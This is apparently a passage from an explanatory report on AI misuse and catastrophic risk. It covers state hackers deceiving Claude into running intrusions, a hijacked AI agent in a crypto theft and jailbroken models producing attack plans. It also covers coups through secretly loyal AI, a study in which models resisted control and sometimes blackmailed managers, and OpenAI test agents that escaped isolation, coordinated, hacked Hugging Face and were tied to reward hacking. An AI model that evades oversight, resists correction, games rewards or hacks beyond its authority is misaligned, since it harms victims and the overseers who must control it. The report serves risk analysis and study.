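Aum's failures give a rough idea of how much an expert AI adviser would have helped. It could have supplied much of the theory that the sect's virologist lacked. It might also have given Asahara honest assessments instead of his lieutenants' exaggerations, and told him years earlier that projects such as the earthquake machines were hopeless. The sect could then have put the money and effort into more promising programmes. This help would probably have mattered most in chemistry, where the sect had already got furthest by following written instructions.

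Advice would have helped less with the practical work. An adviser on a screen can explain a technician's skills, but the user still has to learn them. An AI system that watched through a camera and corrected mistakes would help more, and one that ran laboratory equipment itself might largely remove the need for those skills. The sect would still have needed materials, premises and time. It rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and good advice would not have made it more patient.

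AI could make a plot like Aum's easier or harder to keep secret. If AI agents did the work of accomplices, a plot would need fewer people and would leak less. But a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can monitor requests, refuse them and alert the police. Aum avoided ordinary scientific suppliers because it feared that investigators could trace its purchases, and it might have distrusted a monitored AI service for the same reason. An open-weight model running on the sect's own machines would have left no record with an outside company. "Criminals and state hackers using AI in 2025 and 2026" describes what people with less ambitious aims have tried to do with both kinds of model.

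## Criminals and state hackers using AI in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, monitors how customers use its service. In September 2025 it noticed that a group far more skilled than Aum Shinrikyo was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers.

### A spying campaign run mostly by software

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. Over ten days, it traced the operation, banned the accounts it found and warned the affected organisations.

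In a case Anthropic described a few months earlier, people had still directed the work closely. This time the operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the rest. They got Claude to cooperate by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one operator could in theory supervise about twenty break-ins at once. That leaves fewer people who could give a plot away, but this group's use of Claude also let Anthropic see what it was doing.

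Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Asahara had a similar problem with lieutenants who exaggerated their progress. Anthropic considered Claude's errors an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Outsiders doubted parts of the account. The report includes none of the technical traces that security companies usually publish to help others look for the same intruder. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica why a model would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got refusals and nonsense. Anthropic first announced that the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second, then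 corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret even if it is accurate, because it measures the amount of work and not its difficulty. A few minutes of human judgement may have decided whether a break-in succeeded. The group also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available security tools. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now copy the approach, but a sceptic could equally conclude that a competent team would have done the same work more slowly without AI. Later tests have largely settled whether AI models can do this kind of work, but they can't show how much of it Claude did in 2025.

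### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they needed only minutes. Two days later, the FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group that it calls TraderTraitor. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how the thieves then spent days disguising the money's origin through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. Ordinary software can automate transactions, so this is not evidence that the thieves used AI.

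AI did play a part on the victim's side. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reported that Binance's first findings involved an engineer's compromised laptop. In November, Futurism reported further results of Binance's investigation, which described months of preparation, fake job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. In his view, the change was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did.

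The group's record supports him. In February 2025 the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and investigators reported no role for AI in that theft. The novelty still matters because a company that connects an AI agent to its systems gives it permissions, and an outsider who takes command of the agent gets the same permissions. Making the agent more obedient does not help if it cannot tell its owner's orders from a thief's. "The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face" covers attacks that no person ordered.

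Binance recovered quickly. *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026) reports that Binance began reopening withdrawals on 1 November and that the company says it has replaced about 95% of the loss with its own money. Customers still withdrew a net $4.72 billion in the first days. The longer-term harm may be to fund North Korea's weapons programmes, since American agencies say stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of money for them.

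### Blocked requests and terrorist users

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Countering misuse of AI*, which describes the most notable misuse it had found. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, lists 37 threat groups under that report and one under the report on the spying campaign.

In some cases, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, researchers tried to use Anthropic's models for biological work that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic said it disrupted the activity in every case. David Stiefel, who directs the Initiative's biological policy work, found this encouraging and judged the risks manageable. He also thought the cases left no doubt that some people would try to misuse AI.

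The disclosures are weaker evidence about how well the safeguards work, since a company can report only the misuse it detects. They also do not show that these researchers meant harm. Anthropic says beneficial and harmful biological work are often hard to tell apart.

Outside tests were less reassuring. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* covers a similar exercise by Tech Against Terrorism, in which three in five models failed. These tests show that safeguards often fail to stop a model from answering. They are weaker evidence of whether a novice could carry out the plan, and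 a lack of plans was never what limited Aum.

Some evidence about real terrorists comes from Juelich, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had begun using AI years earlier, and she describes AI as part of its fighting and daily operations. This suggests that AI has made an existing armed group more effective, not that it can give a small sect the power of an army.

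*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, predicts that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. That history is a good reason to doubt that they would build anything like a nanofactory, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would use AI, which is already cheap and becoming more reliable.

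### A frontier model without its safeguards

The spies of 2025 used a model that had imperfect safeguards and was much weaker than today's best. A test by the British government's AI Security Institute suggests what an attacker could do with an unrestrained frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's earlier test networks contained a sequence of deliberate weaknesses, but its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted way in and that its design had gone through a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while an unrelated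 technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. A member of the public using the normal version would have none of these advantages. But someone with the weights could remove the safeguards, so that condition is realistic for the present scenario. The lack of defenders and the extra access are better reasons to expect a lower success rate against a real company.

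Progress has still been very fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of one of the AI Security Institute's easier networks. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, two models completed a much harder network on every attempt.

The security company Irregular tests AI models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the top tier. Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI.

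OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and the institute considers its own results consistent with that rating.

The low price may matter as much as the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the institute gives a median cost of $168. Even if real defenders reduced the chance of success from nearly certain to 1%, an attacker who tried 100 companies would still expect one success, for about $17,000. Repeated attempts on a single company would be less promising, because the first could alert its staff, who might then close the way in.

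Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

### How others could get such a model

OpenAI currently decides who may use Astra without its safeguards. It would lose that control if someone stole the weights, and the control would matter much less if another developer published an equally capable open-weight model.

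Anthropic could end the spying campaign because it controlled access to Claude. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) notes that developers give up that control when they publish a model.

In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and it has since measured a smaller gap. If the old delay still applied, open-weight models would match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027, and that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, between May and September 2027. These dates are rough, because the institute warns that its findings do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest sudden gains. If they do, defenders have a few months to prepare for attackers whose use of the models no company can monitor.

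Hackers who stole an AI model would not have to wait. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model. They thought AI companies would probably need government help to withstand the most capable states. The Binance thieves wanted money, but a group that can spend months getting into one carefully chosen company might do the same to an AI developer to steal its model.

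That file's size would give the owner some protection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. Copying it at 100 million bits per second would take about 22 hours. If the company limited unusual transfers to one million bits per second, copying would take about three months, giving staff much longer to notice. Such limits do little to stop an employee who can carry the file out on a storage device.

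A thief would also need expensive computers to run a frontier model, so stealing one is most useful to governments and rich criminal groups, at least at first. Publishing a model helps them too, along with everyone else who can rent enough hardware.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

Anthropic says it keeps releasing such models because defenders need them. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the spying campaign. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software before attackers had anything similar. A later review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was substantially better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was in practice at finding them. This is somewhat discouraging for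 defenders, who benefit mainly from finding flaws.

Defenders have one large advantage because they can go first. In a made-up example, a network has 20 serious flaws, and a model finds each one with a probability of 90%. The defender runs the model once and repairs everything it finds, and then an attacker runs the same model. For each flaw, there is a 9% chance that the defender misses it and the attacker finds it (0.1 × 0.9), so the attacker has an 85% chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw. If the defender runs the model three times first, that chance falls to about 2%.

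This calculation assumes that each run is independent, but a model may miss the same flaws every time. An attacker with the same model would miss them too, though one with a newer model might find them. The calculation also assumes that the defender repairs everything at once. A hospital may be unable to switch off old equipment, and a small company may have nobody to make the repairs. AI that writes and tests repairs could help, but somebody still has to install them.

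The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends heavily on who gets the better model first and how long the others take to catch up. A six-month delay before open-weight models reach the same level helps only if defenders use that time.

### Predictions about the first major attack

So far no terrorist attack with AI has been large enough to test these arguments. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center imagine that a major attack has already happened and ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. They consider cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and offer two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

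Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, explained the study's reasoning in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). The researchers count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They chose these thresholds because some AI laws use similar ones. The Binance theft was over six times the financial threshold, but it was a robbery and not terrorism.

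Casper thought it fairly easy to predict that the harm would come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that AI companies and government institutes watch most closely. If this forecast covers all terrorism, a bombing planned with a chatbot could prove it wrong by passing the threshold first. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should give conventional attacks similar importance, which makes sense if such a bombing is at least as likely. The nine predictions concern only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so a bombing would not test them.

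He also expected the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. An attack with a well-guarded closed model would refute this, as would one with stolen weights if the company's safeguards had been good. But after an attack, any model that helped would look poorly guarded, so the prediction is much more informative if somebody has rated the safeguards beforehand. Tests like the one by Tech Against Terrorism could provide such ratings if they cover the kind of help the attackers received.

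None of the predictions can fail while no major attack happens. Their immediate use is to tell companies and governments which mistakes to avoid.

### From costly crime to catastrophe

Even an attack that met the Belfer study's threshold of 50 deaths would be very far from ending civilisation. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, some 24 million times as many.

The economic comparison is similar. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and Bostrom's economic threshold is about the loss of half of that for ten years. Such a loss would equal some 26 Binance thefts every day of the decade. This understates the difference, because a theft mostly transfers wealth without destroying it.

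The people who have used AI most effectively so far need society to keep functioning. North Korea can spend stolen cryptocurrency only while somebody will accept it, and spies want their victims to keep producing secrets. Their crimes show that attackers can obtain powerful AI and defeat good defences, but not that these attackers want mass destruction. Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, did want it, but his followers lacked the skill to carry it out.

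An attacker who wanted destruction would be less interested in bank balances than in the power, water and medical systems that depend on computers. Engineers would start repairs immediately, so a catastrophe would require attacking many systems at once and causing harm that outlasted the repairs. AI makes simultaneous attacks easier. At the median price in the British test, 10,000 simultaneous attempts would cost about $1.7 million, less than Aum spent on its weapons. Nobody has shown that AI could also prevent repairs for months or years.

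Biological weapons lack this limit, because a contagious disease can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped. The biological cases in Anthropic's report are therefore worrying, even though there were few of them, Anthropic blocked them, and some may have been innocent. "RAND's study and expert surveys on extinction" considers whether such a disease could kill everyone. An attacker attempting even a smaller catastrophe would face the practical obstacles that defeated Aum.

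## How a small group could use AI to seize a state

A president or general who wants to take over a country already has the trained staff and equipment that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, but the staff may refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Rulers and plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep the government running. If AI systems could do this work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power, even in an established democracy.

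Many political scientists follow Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to unseat its leader. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought also count it as a coup when leaders already in office use AI to escape the control of elections, courts and parliaments. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians could lose control of the state's AI, democracies now decline more often because sitting leaders escape these controls than because of classic coups.

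### Why the Moscow coup of 1991 failed

In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson starts with how people stage coups without AI. The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, for example, failed because people refused orders. The eight plotters included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded almost every armed person in the country. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home, announced that he was too ill to govern, and sent about 4,000 soldiers into the capital.

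Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building with a crowd around him. The plotters wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the building, but its officers refused, and some tank crews had already changed sides. On the third day the defence minister ordered his troops out of the city.

Alpha's men refused partly out of conscience, but they were also thinking of their own futures if the plotters lost. The unit had taken part in an attack that killed civilians in Vilnius that January, and the men felt that the leadership had left them to take the blame. An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of a trial, so it would refuse only if its developers had trained it to.

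Human refusal is also an unreliable check. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in. AI would make less difference in a country whose soldiers already obey such orders.

### AI workers loyal to a few leaders

In the most open route that Davidson and colleagues describe, a head of state or senior officer replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. This might not look like a plot, because each replacement could save money or strengthen the army, and employers normally expect software to obey them. A leader could seize power once he no longer needed the particular people who might refuse to help him. That could happen much earlier than the outcome Drexler warned about, in which states with AI discard their people.

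In a made-up example, a coup needs twenty unit commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty obey is 12%. If perfectly obedient AI replaces fifteen of them, that chance rises to 59%.

A small AI force could matter more than the calculation suggests, because real commanders watch one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they support whoever they expect to win. If everyone knows that some units will obey without question, human officers may conclude that resistance is hopeless. Davidson and colleagues point out that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene.

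They propose guarding against this with rules for AI in government and the armed forces. The systems would have to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gave the order. Governments would also buy them from several independent suppliers, so that no one company or faction could direct them all.

An AI system that follows the law still has to decide who is giving lawful orders. The Moscow plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president was taking over under the Soviet constitution. A system that trusted official announcements would have helped them. To refuse, it would have needed reliable information from people outside the government, and permission to act on it.

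### Secret loyalties

The leaders of an AI company have no army, but their company may supply AI systems to one. Davidson and colleagues worry that an executive could have a secret loyalty built into those systems. The armed forces would test the systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them, and at a chosen moment the systems would act for the executive. An employee with enough access to the training process might do the same, and so might a foreign government that had broken into the company.

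The danger grows if AI does much of the work of developing new AI. A system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors, so a single act of sabotage might eventually affect every system the company sells. Automation would also leave fewer human engineers to notice the sabotage. A conspiracy among people in a large research team has the same weakness as Aum's, because any member may talk, but AI systems doing the research would not reveal the plot if they shared the loyalty.

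The Forethought report recommends audits for secret loyalties and strong security around the training process. In the experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who tested models only from the outside seldom found such loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably found the suspicious examples. This suggests that auditors need to see a company's internal records. But a chief executive under suspicion may control those records, so the auditors would also need a legal right to them and a way to confirm that they were complete.

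### Exclusive access and the Mythos restriction

Even without hidden loyalties to exploit, someone could gain power by keeping the best AI for himself. Company executives and any officials who supervise their work are the obvious candidates. Davidson and colleagues say superhuman AI would help such people most in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. An executive or official might use it for months to gain money, allies and information before doing anything that looked like a coup.

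A lead in AI matters more when progress is faster. If the relevant capability doubles every year, a group three months ahead is about 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If AI research speeds up until the capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the group eight times as capable. This is why Davidson and colleagues worry so much about the period when AI starts to automate AI research.

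They want companies to share their strongest systems with several outside parties, publish what the systems can do, and monitor how their own staff use them. Monitoring staff matters because the ordinary safeguards mostly restrict customers. A company can run a version without those safeguards, such as the one British testers used to measure GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at hacking.

Anthropic tested part of this in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. According to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Access was therefore most restricted for about two months.

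Nobody is known to have used Mythos to gain political power, and Anthropic had a good reason to restrict it, since early release would have helped criminals too. Sharing the model with other organisations was also better, by Forethought's standards, than keeping it inside the company. But Anthropic chose the recipients, so customers and the public had no formal say in who first got such a capable hacking system and had to trust the company's judgement.

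Limiting an AI system to a few users is not dangerous in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably asks anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. Two months of early access to a hacking tool, used to repair software, falls far short of that test. A two-month lead with a system that could run an army or outwit every rival would be much harder to correct afterwards. Releasing such a system widely would not necessarily solve the problem, because terrorists would get the same capabilities.

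### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude for military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both uses would replace people who might refuse an order, so the dispute bears directly on the Forethought argument.

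Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

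NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should have the final say. The government's supporters argue that an elected government should decide military policy, and that commanders cannot depend on a supplier that might withhold a vital tool. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the company reserving control over lawful military uses once the armed forces rely on its product.

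Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views and misusing a law meant for suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage. In October it told the court that the designation meant other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Two courts heard the dispute because the government had used two different statutes, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions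 and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction is useful beyond this case. A secret loyalty is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it, whereas Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not allow. Still, the majority had a reasonable worry. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A government that cannot see inside a model has to take its supplier's word that the published restrictions are the only ones.

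On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

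However the courts finally rule, a company's refusal is a limited check on a government. Anthropic could not stop the department from buying AI from a supplier with fewer objections. The department allowed up to six months to remove Claude. Even a temporary obstacle might matter in a coup, since the one in Moscow collapsed within three days, but a six-month delay would only inconvenience a leader who planned his takeover over several years.

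### An AI that obeys and an AI that refuses

Soldiers' refusal stopped the Moscow coup, and AI that refuses in the same way might help stop others. But AI with strong judgement of its own may also refuse to let people correct it. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested this trade-off in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* by training language models on three sets of written principles, or "constitutions".

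The "virtuous" constitution drew on Aristotle's ethics and emphasised honesty, justice, autonomy and self-worth. The "subordinate" one required models to accept goals set by humans and obey human authority. A third required only that they be helpful and harmless assistants. In each case, an AI model criticised answers and rewrote them to fit the principles, and the researchers trained the final model on the rewritten answers.

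They then measured two kinds of danger. To test whether a model would resist human control, they asked whether it agreed with 779 statements about topics such as gaining power or avoiding oversight. They also put larger models in 240 simulated workplace scenarios. In each one, the model read staff messages announcing a decision, such as to replace it or require approval for its actions, and the researchers recorded whether it acted against that decision. To measure misuse, they gave the models harmful requests, including ones for help with weapons, crime and misinformation.

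The virtuous models resisted control the most and the subordinate models the least. The subordinate models were also the most likely to do harm for a user, and the virtuous models the least likely. These results held for models of several sizes. The researchers also took a model that already had ordinary safety training and trained it further in either subordination or virtue. Training in subordination made it easier to control but also easier to misuse, while training in virtue made it harder to control.

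Del Pinal and colleagues argue that a system which obeys authority against its own judgement will also obey people in authority who have bad aims. This is probably right, but their misuse tests mostly imitate a criminal asking for help rather than a president ordering arrests through official channels. They plan to study misuse by people in authority later.

Their measure of resistance is also broad. In the workplace scenarios, a model counted as acting against a decision whether it blackmailed a manager or only asked him to reconsider. The Alpha officers who refused to storm the parliament did not try to take over the KGB, and an AI system could likewise refuse to take part in a coup while allowing people to switch it off or replace it.

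Anthropic tries to combine the two in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude disagrees.

The compromise fails if a tyrant controls the oversight. A ruler who can retrain or replace any system that refuses him will soon have one that obeys, much as the Chinese commanders replaced General Xu. One remedy is to require several independent people to approve any change to the systems that run an army or police force. A coup would then need human cooperation again, though perhaps from only a few people.

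### Rival systems, human soldiers and slow armies

Courts, opposition parties and several companies might stop a coup if they all had AI as good as the government's, because they could use it to expose the plot and keep essential services running. Davidson and colleagues agree that this would help, so they recommend using several AI suppliers and sharing AI widely.

But the number of suppliers can be misleading. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares using several suppliers to the old practice of dividing armed forces so that one can block another's coup, and adds that it works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, if a state bought AI from three rival companies that all rented computers from the same cloud provider, whoever controlled the provider could switch off all three. A government therefore needs to know how few organisations a plotter would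 have to control to leave the state with no working alternative.

A more basic objection is that people still hold the weapons. Software cannot arrest a prime minister or stand guard at a television station, and in 2026 no country has a robot army that could. For now AI would mostly help plotters who already had soldiers on their side, by doing the work of planners, clerks and informers. This need for soldiers greatly lowers the danger today. The objection is weaker for later years, because armies are buying autonomous weapons for ordinary military reasons, and a plotter would need only enough automated force to deter the remaining human soldiers from fighting it.

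Armies are also slow to adopt new technology, and generals have good reasons to distrust machines that make unexplained mistakes. But a large army can adopt AI quickly when the risk seems low. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service, had almost 1.7 million users, more than half of the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff. Most users presumably want help with documents and analysis, and they can still refuse an order. A war could speed up riskier uses too, because a country that kept people in every decision might lose to one that did not.

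### Whom the checks would protect

A rule that AI must never help to overthrow a government protects bad governments as well as good ones. If officers in a dictatorship wanted to remove a ruler who had cancelled elections, AI that followed the rule would refuse to help them. The ruler might use the same AI every day for policing and administration without asking it to do anything that looked like a coup. Since elected leaders now cause most democratic decline, a rule that stopped only challengers would leave much of the danger in place.

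Such a rule could instead be based on methods, telling AI to refuse anyone, in office or not, who tries to cancel an election, ignore a court's final ruling or arrest legislators for their votes. This would be fairer, but someone would have to write the list and decide hard cases. A government that supervised AI companies closely could press them to interpret the list in its favour, and the Pentagon dispute shows how much pressure a government can apply to a company it dislikes.

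Large AI companies would also benefit. Small competitors may not be able to afford audits and secure computers, and a government that wants only trusted suppliers will probably choose established ones. If the checks reduced the number of companies able to supply the state, they would weaken the protection that comes from having several suppliers. Public funding for audits would help with the cost. Letting courts, legislatures and opposition parties use the same AI as the executive would do more, because they could then check the government's claims without relying on its staff.

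*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents lack loyalty and a spirit of sacrifice and may develop in ways a regime can't control. It also argues that AI would leave these states with many unemployed and angry citizens. But a ruler who no longer needed these citizens, as in Drexler's warning, would have little to fear from them.

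Loyalty is a more serious problem for a would-be dictator. The officials he dismissed might have noticed that an AI system was misreporting events or pursuing some aim of its own. Without them, he would have to rely on other AI systems to watch it. If those systems shared its faults, the software could end up running the state while he still believed he was in charge.

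## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

For nine days in July 2026, OpenAI did not know that AI agents it was testing had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had ordered the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own. It is the best documented case of AI software acting outside its operators' control, because OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published long accounts of it.

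### From a note in May to a break-in in July

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal system asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another and no internet access, but one got online on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May.

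On 4 July the agents used the shared system so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security staff closed the gaps they found and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The people leading this response did not know that the agents had been talking to one another. OpenAI allowed testing to resume on 7 July.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Their isolation failed again, and on 8 July they set up a new message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 more.

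The fullest account of the next five days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that a few coordinators assigned work to hundreds of others. About 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. Of the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the board, over 90% quickly joined in.

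The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th and announced the break-in on the 16th, before OpenAI had realised that its agents were responsible.

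By then agents had also begun attacking OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of its research clusters. A security alert that day finally prompted an investigation. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

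### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to how it trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the model can score well by cheating, it may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had searched more and more often for hidden files and for the code that marked their work, behaviour that the training had reinforced.

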